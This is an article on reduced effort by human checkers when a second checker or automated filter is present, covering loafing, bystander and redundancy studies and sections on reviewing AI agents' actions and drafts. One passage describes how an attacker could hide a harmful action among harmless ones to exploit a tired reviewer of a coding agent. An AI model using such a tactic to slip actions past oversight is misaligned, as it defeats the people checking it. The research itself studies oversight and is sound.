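# Reduced effort by human checkers when an automated or second checker is present

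## What double checking is and why effort may fall

Double checking means having two checkers, human or machine, inspect the same work so that one can catch errors the other misses. Hospitals double check doses of dangerous drugs, breast screening programmes have two radiologists read the same X-ray images, and aircraft carry at least two people who can watch the autopilot. When people do both checks, researchers call it human redundancy. Its value depends on each checker working about as carefully as they would alone, and psychologists have had reasons to doubt that they do since the late 1960s.

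A nurse on a hospital ward draws up a dose of insulin and shows the syringe and vial to a colleague, who checks them and countersigns. The colleague knows that a trained person has already read the order and measured the dose, and the first nurse knew while measuring that somebody else would check it. Either of them might take a little less care for that reason. Errors in this kind of work can kill. *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident*, by Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, describes a patient at a cancer centre in Edmonton, Canada, who in 2006 received in four hours a dose of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil meant to last four days. She died 22 days later, according to Medical News Today.

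Checkers may put in less effort when they know about another checker, and the value of double checking depends on how large the drop is. Two nurses who each look slightly less carefully may still protect the patient much better than one nurse would, but if both look much less carefully, the second check may add almost nothing.

### Kinds of double check

In parallel checking, two checkers examine the same thing at the same time, as two pilots do when they monitor an autopilot. In sequential checking, one person checks the work after another has finished, so the first knows that someone will check it again and the second knows that someone already has.

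Sequential checks can also be blinded, meaning that the second checker does not see the first checker's findings, or nonblinded. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that works to prevent drug errors, recommends blinded checks for a small number of high-risk tasks and calls them independent double checks. Its definition, in *Independent Double Checks*, requires two people to check separately, without knowing each other's results. The insulin request does not meet this definition if the first nurse announces the dose while handing over the syringe, because the colleague then knows what result to expect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such confirmations "primed" in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of 14 studies, and caution that a documented second check was not necessarily independent.

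A radiologist who reads an image blind cannot see the other radiologist's findings, but still knows that the other has read the image or will read it. Blinding can therefore stop a checker from copying an answer, but the checker may still feel reassured that someone else is also checking.

The other checker may also be a machine, such as a barcode scanner that compares a drug with the order or software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Psychologists developed their theories of shared effort by studying groups of people, so whether the theories also apply to people working with machines has to be tested separately.

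### Measuring effort and measuring results

Researchers can measure how hard a checker works by recording the time spent, the share of an image inspected, or the number of times the checker opens the underlying data to verify a decision. They can measure how well the checker performs by the catch rate, the share of real errors detected, and by the number of false alarms, which are correct items marked as errors.

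People can look at most of an image and still miss much of what is in it. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had participants search noisy images for the letter E among similar-looking Fs, a laboratory imitation of mammogram reading. Each image was blurred except in a small window that followed the mouse, so the software recorded how much of the image a person had uncovered and for how long. Participants who worked alone uncovered about 89% of the image area but found only about 40% of the targets. Mouse movements show where a person looked, but attention is harder to measure.

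Results alone can also mislead. Several mammography studies have compared the number of cancers found by one reader and by two. Some report a small advantage for two readers and others report none. Reduced effort could explain the weak results, but so could several other factors, and Cymek points out that the studies neither measured effort directly nor examined the first and second readers separately. Researchers also need to count false alarms, because a checker who flags more items will usually catch more real errors but also cause more wasted follow-up. A low number of false alarms does not by itself show skill, since a checker who barely looks will also raise few.

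### Shouting, clapping and lost effort

The suspicion that people do less when others share the work is about a century old. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer whose work Schimmel and Daniel describe in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, had men pull on a rope alone and in groups. Pairs pulled at 93% of the sum of their individual strengths and groups of eight at 49%. The men may have tried less hard in groups, or they may have tried just as hard but pulled at slightly different moments and in slightly different directions.

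Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, set out to separate the two, using noise instead of rope-pulling. In their first experiment, eight groups of six male students clapped or cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone or in groups of two, four or six. Pairs produced 71% of the sound pressure the same people would have produced separately, groups of four produced 51% and groups of six 40%. This repeated Ringelmann's finding but did not explain it, because the loss could have come from sound waves cancelling each other or voices being out of step.

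For the second experiment, the researchers blindfolded 36 students and played a loud recording of people shouting through their headphones, so that they could not hear themselves or each other. On some trials, a student shouted alone but believed that one or five others were shouting too. Poor coordination could not reduce output on these trials, because there was nobody to coordinate with. Students produced 82% of their solo output when they thought one other person was shouting, and 74% when they thought five others were. In real pairs and real groups of six, tested the same way, they produced 66% and 36%. Latané and his co-authors concluded that about half of the loss came from poor coordination and half from social loafing, their term for putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone.

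In an earlier rope-pulling experiment, Ingham and colleagues (1974) used the same trick with blindfolds. Participants pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed one other person was pulling. But the idle participants stood and watched, so the fewer people a participant thought were pulling, the more he thought were watching, and an audience might make people try harder. Latané and colleagues removed this problem by keeping the audience the same size throughout.

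In the pseudo-groups, the first imaginary partner produced a loss of 18 percentage points, and four more added only another 8. Loafing can therefore occur with as few as two people.

Checking is very different from shouting, because each person's noise adds to the group's total, whereas two checkers who catch the same error achieve no more than one. Latané and colleagues offered three explanations for their results, and some apply to checking better than others. One was that people expect others to slack and hold back to keep things fair. Another was that people aim to do enough instead of as much as possible, and enough is easier to reach with help. The researchers thought this unlikely in their own experiment, since they kept asking the students to shout as loudly as they could. It seems much more plausible for a nurse or a radiologist, who has to decide on every case when a check has been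 careful enough.

Their remaining explanation concerned reward. Suppose a group of *n* people earns approval in proportion to its total output, and the members share that approval equally because nobody can tell their contributions apart. If everyone works at full capacity, each member receives as much as he would have earned alone. But a member who adds one unit of effort gets back only 1/*n* of what that unit earns, so in a pair the return on extra effort is half of what it would be for someone working alone. He also receives a share of what the others earn whether or not he works, which gives him a reason to free ride.

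### Bystanders and responsibility

Responsibility can decrease in the same way as reward. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, studied diffusion of responsibility, which means feeling less personally responsible because others could also act. Each of 72 students sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One voice began to stammer, choke and ask for help, as if in an epileptic seizure, and the researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report it. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so the student could not find out whether anyone else had acted.

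Of the 13 students who believed they alone could hear the victim, 85% reported the seizure before the victim's voice was cut off. The figure was 62% among the 26 who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among the 13 who believed four others were.

Darley and Latané calculated the chance that at least one bystander responds as 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, where *P* is the chance that one bystander acts and *n* is the number of bystanders. With the percentages above, the victim has an 85% chance of help from a lone bystander, about 86% from two and about 84% from five. Each person's lower chance of responding in larger groups almost exactly cancelled the benefit of having more people. Early in the seizure, however, the victim was worse off with many listeners. At 45 seconds, about half of lone bystanders had responded, while the calculated chance of help from a group of five was still zero.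 The formula assumes that bystanders decide independently, which was true of students in separate rooms and is less true of colleagues on a ward.

The students misjudged their own behaviour. Those in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had made no difference to what they did. Nurses and radiologists would probably say the same if asked whether they ease off when a colleague is also checking, which is one more reason to measure effort directly.

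The bystander effect has held up reasonably well. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York prompted the research, but historical work published in 2007 cast doubt on the story that dozens of neighbours heard the attack and did nothing. The effect also doesn't apply to every kind of help. In *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people who imagined being the only witness were more likely to choose calling the police or helping the victim, but no more likely to choose confronting the perpetrator or asking others for help.

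A bystander to a seizure also has plain evidence that something is wrong, whereas a checker has to look for an error that usually does not exist. Looking less carefully does not feel like ignoring a cry for help. The two situations are similar in the sense of shared responsibility but less similar in other ways.

### What makes loafing stronger or weaker

In a 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies of social loafing, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams found that people working collectively put in less effort than people working alone, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. At that difference, a person of average effort in a group would rank at about the 33rd percentile among people working alone. The effect is moderate, and it varied widely between studies. Karau and Williams explained the variation with the collective effort model, in which people work hard to the extent that they expect their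 effort to affect an outcome they care about.

Four of the conditions they identified bear directly on checking. People loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate their individual contribution, when their contribution duplicates someone else's, and when they expect their partner to perform well. They loaf less when they value the task.

A double check duplicates work by design, which may reduce effort. The effect of identifiability is less clear. A countersignature records who checked the dose but not how closely, and if both nurses miss an error that does no visible harm, probably nobody will ask how carefully they checked. Expectations depend on the partner. A junior nurse who follows a senior one, or a person who follows a machine that is nearly always right, has good reason to expect the work to be correct already. The value of the task should help sustain effort, since most nurses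 care a great deal about keeping patients safe. The theory does not establish which of these factors has the stronger effect.

Studies of bystanders give mixed evidence on whether people do less when someone competent is present. In the seizure experiment, all five students who believed that the other listener was a premedical student with experience of emergency wards reported the seizure. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to step in when they could identify someone competent among those present. Neither result is strong, because the first comes from only five students and the second concerns stated willingness rather than actual behavior.

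Working with others can also raise effort. People often perform simple, well-practised tasks better when others are present, an effect known as social facilitation. Partners may compete when each person's contribution is visible. People also sometimes work harder because they expect a partner to do badly, which psychologists call social compensation. The theory therefore does not imply that double checking must lower effort.

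### Things that look like loafing

Poor checking by one of two checkers does not show that the other's presence caused it. ISMP lists several reasons why double checks in hospitals fail: habit, trust in the colleague, deference to a senior, interruptions, a tendency to stop looking once the first details seem right, and the belief that someone else will catch any mistake. Only the last is plainly diffusion of responsibility, though trust in the colleague is close to it.

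Automation complacency means checking a reliable machine too little because it is usually right, whether or not anyone else is checking. An operator who has seen an alarm system make the correct decision many times may stop verifying it even when working alone. People can become similarly confident in a routine. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, a nurse explained why repeating a full check of an unchanged dose seemed pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This reasoning is about the dose, so it would apply even without a second nurse.

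Effort can also fall as a session goes on, for reasons unrelated to a partner. In the first of Cymek's experiments, with blinded checks, participants spent an average of 8.8 seconds on each image in the first quarter of the session and 6.9 seconds in the last. Search time fell in almost the same way for people working in pairs and for people working alone on the same images in the same order. Without the solo group, the drop could have been mistaken for loafing. The catch rate did not fall significantly, so the faster pace may have come as much from practice as from fading attention.

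People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists who read screening mammograms, for example, see roughly three to five cancers in every thousand cases. Some airports try to counter the effect by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images of bags, so that screeners see threats more often. The effect is as strong for a lone checker as for a pair, so a pair's low catch rate on rare errors is not evidence of loafing.

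All three problems also affect people who check alone, so only a comparison with lone checkers can isolate the effect of a partner. Both groups need the same material, time pressure, rate of errors and amount of other work, with other conditions also equal. If people in pairs then spend less time or look up less information, the likely cause is that they know someone else is checking.

The students in the shouting experiments performed both alone and in groups, and Latané and colleagues acknowledged that the students might have saved their strength for the solo trials, when their own output could earn them credit. Cymek avoided this problem by assigning each participant to only one condition, though this requires more participants. Cymek also told the participants in pairs that only their joint performance would be evaluated, a common instruction in this research. A drop in effort under that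 instruction could come from having a partner, from losing individual evaluation, or from both, so a hospital that keeps individual records might see a smaller drop.

Comparisons between checking alone and checking with a partner are hardest to interpret when the partner is a machine. If two people monitor the same automated system, removing one person leaves the system in place, so trust in the system affects both conditions equally. If the machine is the partner, removing it also removes the thing the person trusts. A person who checks less alongside a reliable machine may be loafing, complacent, or sensibly putting effort where it is needed, and a comparison with checking alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

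## The arithmetic of two checkers and models of checking effort

Suppose one checker catches a share *p* of the errors in a piece of work and another catches a share *q*. An error gets past both only if the first misses it, with probability 1 − *p*, and the second misses it too, with probability 1 − *q*. If one checker's misses have nothing to do with the other's, the chance that both miss is the product of the two, and the pair's joint catch rate is

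1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If two checkers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 30% × 30% = 9% of errors, so together they catch 91%. Darley and Latané used the same formula for bystanders.

### How much effort a pair can lose

The pair reaches 91% only if both people work as carefully as they would alone. Say that both slacken by the same amount, to a lower catch rate *x*. Together they now catch 1 − (1 − *x*)², and they do exactly as well as one careful checker when this equals *p*. Solving for *x* gives the break-even catch rate:

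*x* = 1 − √(1 − *p*)

If a checker working alone catches 70% of errors, two checkers each need to catch about 45% to do as well. Between 45% and 70%, the pair still catches more errors than one careful checker, but fewer than the 91% that the hospital or airline probably expected. Below 45%, one checker who knows that nobody else will look does better than the pair.

| Catch rate of one careful checker | Joint rate if neither slackens | Break-even rate for each of two | Largest proportional drop each can afford |
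|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 23% | 44% |
| 50% | 75% | 29% | 41% |
| 70% | 91% | 45% | 35% |
| 90% | 99% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 90% | 9% |

Good checkers can slacken less than poor ones before adding a second checker stops helping. If a nurse working alone catches 99% of dosing errors, two nurses who each catch 89% protect the patient slightly less well. In the seizure experiment, students who thought one other person was listening had a reporting rate of 62%, just above the break-even rate of 61%.

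False alarms add up in the same way if the pair flags whatever either member flags. Two checkers who each wrongly flag 5% of correct items will together flag nearly 10%.

An automated check works equally well whether or not a person is also checking, so only the person's catch rate changes. Suppose a developer who approves an AI agent's commands one at a time catches 70% of the dangerous ones. The company then installs a safety filter, which automatically blocks or flags risky commands before they run, and the developer's rate falls to 20%. If the filter catches a share *f*, the two together catch 1 − 0.8 × (1 − *f*), which equals 70% when *f* is 62.5%. A filter that catches 80% more than makes up for the developer's drop, with a joint rate of 84%. If the filter catches only 50%, the joint rate is 60%, and the company is less safe than before. Had the developer stayed at 70%, the joint rates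 would have been 94% with the first filter and 85% with the second.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the misses are independent. Suppose there are 100 errors, half plain and half subtle, and two checkers each catch 95% of the plain ones and 45% of the subtle ones. Each catches 70% overall, as before. Together they catch nearly all the plain errors but only about 70% of the subtle ones, for a total of 85% instead of 91%, even though neither has copied the other or reduced their effort. In the extreme case, 70 errors are so plain that both checkers catch them and 30 are invisible to both, so the second checker adds nothing.

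For two equal checkers, the gain over one checker is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. In the example *ρ* is about 0.3, so the second check adds about 15 percentage points instead of 21. Correlation also leaves less room for reduced effort. If *ρ* stays at 0.3, the break-even rate rises from 45% to about 53%.

Independence is unusual even among machine parts. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, point out that redundant components may bear the same external loads and so fail together, though a spare usually still lowers the chance of failure. Two nurses might both make an error because of a smudged label, bad light or the same training, and blinding removes none of these causes. A different kind of checker may help more. A barcode scanner can read the drug's code even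 when the printed label is hard to read, but it will pass any dose that the doctor ordered wrongly, and a nurse may notice some of those. To find out how often a person and a machine miss the same errors, researchers have to run both on the same cases and count the errors that neither caught.

### Guards at nuclear plants

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the Stanford University political scientist Scott Sagan, added reduced effort to this arithmetic at a time when American officials were adding guards to nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints, Sagan wrote that people in an organisation, unlike engineers' spare parts, know about their backups and may become less reliable because they believe others will make up for it. He called this social shirking.

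The numbers in Sagan's illustration appear in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are therefore 60% effective each, and the joint formula gives 84% for the pair. The joint figure is 83% for three guards, 76% for four and 56% for five. With six guards, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero, so the force's does too.

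Bunn objected that nobody had public data on how strongly guards shirk, and that the collapse comes from subtracting a fixed 15 points for each added guard. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there. Effort might even rise as guards are added. Guards at some American nuclear plants had told a watchdog group that they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. Bunn proposed settling the question with data from the mock attacks that these plants already had to undergo.

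Sagan had two other worries. More components mean more chances of a failure that takes out all the rest, such as an engine fire on an aircraft or a guard secretly working for the attackers. People may also respond to extra protection by taking more risks, which he called overcompensation. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms in a model where managers keep hiring guards until security seems adequate. Infiltrators among the new guards made security fall again. Social shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause such a fall, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. Yellman (2006) argued in *Redundancy in Designs*, another *Risk Analysis* article, that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

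Most double checks involve two checkers, and Sagan's illustration is fairly encouraging for pairs. If a guard working alone is 75% effective, adding a second helps as long as each stays above 50%, and he puts each guard in the pair at 60%. The illustration is pessimistic about adding a fourth and fifth guard. All of these results depend on a rate of shirking that he assumed rather than measured.

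### Why a partner lowers effort

The collective effort model, introduced above, implies that checkers work hard only if looking harder makes them more likely to find an error, finding it changes the result, and they care about the result. A partner affects the second condition. If a nurse's colleague catches 70% of errors, the nurse's own catch changes the result only for the other 30%. The nurse acts on an estimate of the colleague's catch rate, which may be wrong.

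Cymek and two co-authors give this model as one reason to expect loafing among people who monitor automated systems, and add that one diligent person can usually check such a system completely. In the laboratory task in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), two people working together did not cover significantly more than one person working alone.

Economists reach a similar prediction by assuming self-interest. In Cheng's *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005), each member of a team monitors a system independently. Effort is a burden that becomes enormous as a member's chance of missing an error approaches zero. If everybody misses an error, the system crashes and every member is punished. Each member therefore weighs the burden of a little more effort against the punishment multiplied by the chance that all the others will miss the error. That chance is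 smaller in a larger team, so each member makes less effort.

Cheng proves that adding members to a team makes crashes rarer only if cutting a member's miss rate by 1% raises the effort needed for the next small cut by more than 1%. Otherwise, the extra people make no difference or make crashes more common.

The borderline case, where the figure is exactly 1%, corresponds to an ordinary kind of checking in which a person searches steadily and has the same chance each minute of finding an error they have not found yet. Halving the chance of a miss then always takes the same number of extra minutes. In this case, team size makes no difference in Cheng's model, because two checkers together spend the same number of minutes as one would alone, and the same share of errors gets through. If they also divide the blame, so that each suffers half the punishment, twice as many errors get through as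 with one checker. Latané and colleagues described the same reward problem for shouting.

Cheng derives this result without data, assuming that checkers care only about their own effort and punishment. Nurses also care about the patient, so a missed error matters more to each of them and both put in more effort, but each still has a reason to rely on the other.

The way two checkers divide the work also matters. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats reliability as a public good, something people enjoy whether or not they contributed to it, and distinguishes cases where it depends on everyone's total effort, on the least effort anyone makes, or on the greatest. Two radiologists who search an image in different orders come close to the total-effort case. If both search in the same order, they cover the same ground, and only the longer search counts. Where one nurse checks the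 drug and another checks the patient's identity, the patient's safety depends on the less careful of the two.

### Checking in proportion to the errors left

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) also assumes a steady search in its model of a worker who checks drafts written by an AI system. The worker chooses the checking time that minimises the total expected time, including any time that people lose later because of a missed error. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 minutes to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, which is the 5 minutes of searching divided by the 590 minutes saved by finding and repairing an error.

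Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. The worker should spend about 18 minutes on each draft if 30% of drafts are wrong, 12 minutes if 10% are wrong, and less than one minute if 1% are wrong. In all three cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better drafter therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with errors, until it is so good that the worker should stop checking.

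The same calculation applies if the drafts improve because a filter screens them first, provided the remaining errors are no harder to find. A worker who follows the rule catches 97% of the errors when 30% of drafts are wrong, but only 15% when 1% are. The worker has used the filter to save time, which is close to what Sagan called overcompensation, and the final product is as clean as before, though someone who measured only the catch rate would take this for carelessness. If the filter removes the easy errors and leaves the difficult ones, searching takes longer and is less worthwhile, so the worker should let somewhat more errors through.

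These results are derived, and they assume that whoever saves the checking time also takes into account all the time lost to an escaped error. A reviewer who never hears about the 600 minutes will check less than the derived amount.

### Busy and tired reviewers

Lijo's model includes the time spent checking but not the delay to other work waiting in the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that receives tasks at random and either does them by hand or reviews an AI draft. Some of the errors that escape come back later as extra work. The formula for the average wait contains the factor *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 1 when the team is half busy and 9 when it is 90% busy, so a little more checking can make the queue much longer when the team is already busy.

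In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who takes this into account should examine only the riskier drafts when the queue is long, and examine even those less closely. Errors the reviewer misses then return as rework and make the queue longer. The result has not been tested on reviewers, but it gives another reason for low effort besides loafing, because a busy reviewer would check less in the same way without a second checker.

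Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. A filter scored the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent, such as deleting files or deploying software, and sent the reviewer every action above a threshold. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then became two percentage points less reliable with each additional action, to a minimum of 20%. When the filter sent everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. At the safest threshold, the filter sent 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer could handle 50 actions before tiring, the safest threshold sent 72% of actions. In that case, 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the filter sent everything.

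Turan chose mostly difficult actions, which partly explains why so many dangerous ones got through. The middle peak follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. No people took part. The simulation still shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a filter that escalated 88% of routine actions, and never against one that escalated 26%.

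A filter that handles routine actions reduces fatigue by leaving the reviewer fewer actions to read and more attention for each, which should raise the catch rate on those that remain. But a reviewer who knows that the filter has already approved the easy cases might start loafing and trust it with the harder ones too. Turan's simulation includes only the effect on fatigue, because its reviewer has no beliefs about the filter.

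### Knowing what the other layer catches

Checking less is a sensible use of time if the checker knows roughly what the other layer catches. A small misjudgment can have large consequences, because the decision about how much to check depends on how many errors remain. Someone who believes that a filter catches 99% of errors when it catches 90% is off by nine percentage points, but expects only a tenth of the errors that actually get through.

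Suppose 30% of drafts contain an error and the filter removes nine-tenths of these, so that 3% of drafts are still wrong. Using Lijo's figures, the worker should check each draft for about six minutes. A worker who thinks that only 0.3% are wrong will not check at all, because that rate is below the threshold at which checking is worthwhile. Skipping the check saves about six and a half minutes per draft but loses about 13 minutes later, through errors that the check would have caught. Lijo also proves that trusting too much wastes more time than trusting too little. Believing that a drafter makes a tenth as many errors as it does can waste as much as 33 minutes per draft, while believing that it makes ten times as many wastes about seven.

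The problem is harder when two people check each other's work, because the share of errors each one catches depends on how much checking they expect the other to do. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and each of two checkers assumes that the other will do the full 12-minute check that a lone worker should do. Each then expects only 0.85% of drafts to still be wrong after the other's check, which is too few to be worth checking again. Each would be right to skip the check if the other did it, but neither does, so all the errors go out.

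Lijo tested how a wrong estimate of the error rate affects AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures that it could look up one at a time in company filings. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The instructions counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. In one part of the experiment, the true rate was 30%, and reviewers given that rate checked thoroughly and missed no errors. Lijo told other reviewers that the rate was 3%, and in 29 of 40 reviews they looked up nothing. They missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the 40 reviews.

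The reviewers who skipped the lookups were following the costs in their instructions, under which a full check was not worthwhile at the stated 3% error rate. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, and every error that escaped came from a review that looked up no such line. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

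One prediction of the model failed. Lijo had expected checking to rise gradually with the error rate, but in almost every review the reviewer checked either all nine figures or none, switching from none to all at an error rate between 2% and 5%. The experiment used one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it shows that false information about another layer can make a reviewer fail even when it reasons correctly from that information. People rarely receive an explicit error rate, and Lijo does not claim that they would behave the same way.

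A worker has to check many drafts to learn reliably how well the other layer performs. With the costs in Lijo's example, a worker would have to check 352 drafts in full and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was low enough to stop checking. A worker who has already stopped gets no such evidence, and will usually learn that the other layer is worse than expected only when a missed error causes trouble.

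## Experiments with two people watching the same automated system

Psychologists have tested how two people check the same automated system in parallel, using flight simulators and a simulated chemical plant. The earlier experiments, in flight simulators, suggested that a second person can add very little, but they could not show why.

### Two-person crews in a flight simulator

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, asked whether a second crew member protects against two mistakes with automated aids. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not signal it. A commission error is following the aid's instruction when other instruments show that it is wrong.

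People working alone make both mistakes often. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same research programme, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew a simulated aircraft alone. They steered with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced the events needing a response, but it failed to announce six events out of 100. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, leaving plenty for a second person to catch, while students without it missed 0.18. Nobody had a partner, so the difference is due to automation complacency and not loafing.

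For the crew experiment, the researchers recruited 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and 96 in pairs. Everyone knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always accurate. One member of each pair, chosen at random, was the pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the screen but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's radio and navigation work. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

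On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. Crew size did not significantly affect either number. Students warned about both kinds of error during training made fewer commission errors than students with ordinary training (2.59 against 3.84), but the warning did not reduce omission errors.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each miss 31% and their misses are independent, the pair misses only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six, so a second careful person should have made a large difference.

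Loafing could explain why the crews did no better, and there was already some evidence of it in monitoring tasks. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. But the co-pilots may also have been too busy with their multiplication, or may have noticed a problem without getting the pilot to act on it. Both students may also have trusted the aid at the same moments, so their misses would not have been independent. The researchers recorded the crew's responses but not how carefully each person watched, and Cymek and colleagues later said this was why the experiment could not show loafing.

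Professional pilots also made these errors in a companion simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, apparently the one Mosier and colleagues published in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. Cymek and colleagues count the 2001 study among those that found no obvious benefit from teams. According to Skitka, however, the Ames simulation included only two-person crews, so it offers no direct comparison with pilots working alone.

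### The simulated control room

Researchers can find out whether a partner changes how carefully someone watches only if they use a task in which checking can be recorded. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Technische Universität Berlin used a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room, in which one person does three tasks at once.

The first task is mental arithmetic. The screen shows the actual and required amounts of several chemicals for ten seconds, and the participant works out the differences and orders what is missing. The participant also drains and refills two cooling vessels by opening and closing valves in a fixed order, which takes 14 to 38 seconds per cycle.

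In the third task, the participant monitors an automated system that controls a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the screen shows a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action the system is about to take. The participant can check the diagnosis by clicking to open two raw readings, such as temperature or pressure. If the readings contradict the diagnosis, the participant takes manual control. A chamber disappears after five seconds unless the participant starts checking, and each reading opened adds three seconds.

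The software logs every click, so researchers can count how often a participant opened both readings, which they call a full cross-check. Each check takes time away from the arithmetic and the valves, so participants have a reason to skip some.

*Human Redundancy in Automation Monitoring* (Domeinski and colleagues, 2007) compared people who believed they were monitoring alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) repeated the comparison with 46 participants, some of whom expected feedback on their own performance. In both studies, people who believed they had a partner made significantly fewer cross-checks and were more likely to miss an automation failure than people working alone.

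An experiment by Marold (2011), summarised in Bertović's *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2016), makes it less likely that the partner's presence distracted people or simply made the session feel less serious. Marold's participants also put in less effort with an imaginary partner than alone, including when they heard that the partner was motivated to do well. When they heard instead that the partner might be loafing, they put in more effort, an example of social compensation. Since only the description of the partner changed, what people believed about the partner must have affected how much they checked.

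These studies showed that individuals checked less when working in pairs, but a hospital or an airline needs to know whether two people together still check more than one. Cymek and colleagues point out that neither the 2007 nor the 2013 study compared a pair's combined performance with that of a single operator. The comparison would have been difficult anyway, because participants working alone already checked about as much as the task allowed, leaving a pair little room to do better.

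### What a pair covers together

In their 2016 experiment, Cymek and colleagues randomly assigned 36 people, 35 of them students, to work alone or with a partner. The experimenter introduced the partners to each other, seated them side by side with a movable wall between them, and told them not to talk. Each partner was solely responsible for their own arithmetic and valve tasks, but the two shared responsibility for the monitoring. Only the team's performance would be evaluated, and if one partner detected an error, the trial would count as correctly checked for both.

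Participants then monitored 144 chambers over about 48 minutes without a break. The researchers counted a chamber as checked by the pair if at least one partner had opened both readings.

| Who checked | Chambers fully cross-checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125.00 | 87% |
| Two people who each check at the solo rate (calculated) | about 137 | 95% |

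People with a partner made about a quarter fewer full cross-checks than people working alone, a statistically significant difference. Together, a pair covered about 13 more chambers than one person alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. The last row applies the formula for two independent checkers to the solo rate. By this estimate, a pair would have covered about 25 more chambers than one person if neither partner had reduced their effort.

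The pairs therefore kept about half of the gain they could have had. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person, but these averages suggest a weaker effect. With a solo rate of 78%, a pair would do no better than one person if each partner's rate fell to about 53%, or 76 chambers, and people with partners stayed above that.

The experiment was too small to settle the matter. The published averages and test statistic imply a 95% confidence interval for the pair's advantage that runs from about 6 chambers fewer than one person to about 31 more, which includes both no gain and the full gain of 25. The true range is probably wider, because the published test has as many scores as participants, which suggests that each pair's joint total was counted twice. The drop in individual effort is better established, but its size is just as uncertain. The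 same calculation gives a loss of between 2 and 53 checks.

Two partners together made about 169 full cross-checks, 57 more than one person alone, but 44 of them were on chambers that the other partner had also checked. If the partners had been free to divide the chambers, 144 checks would have covered every one. But then nobody would have checked a chamber that the responsible partner skipped.

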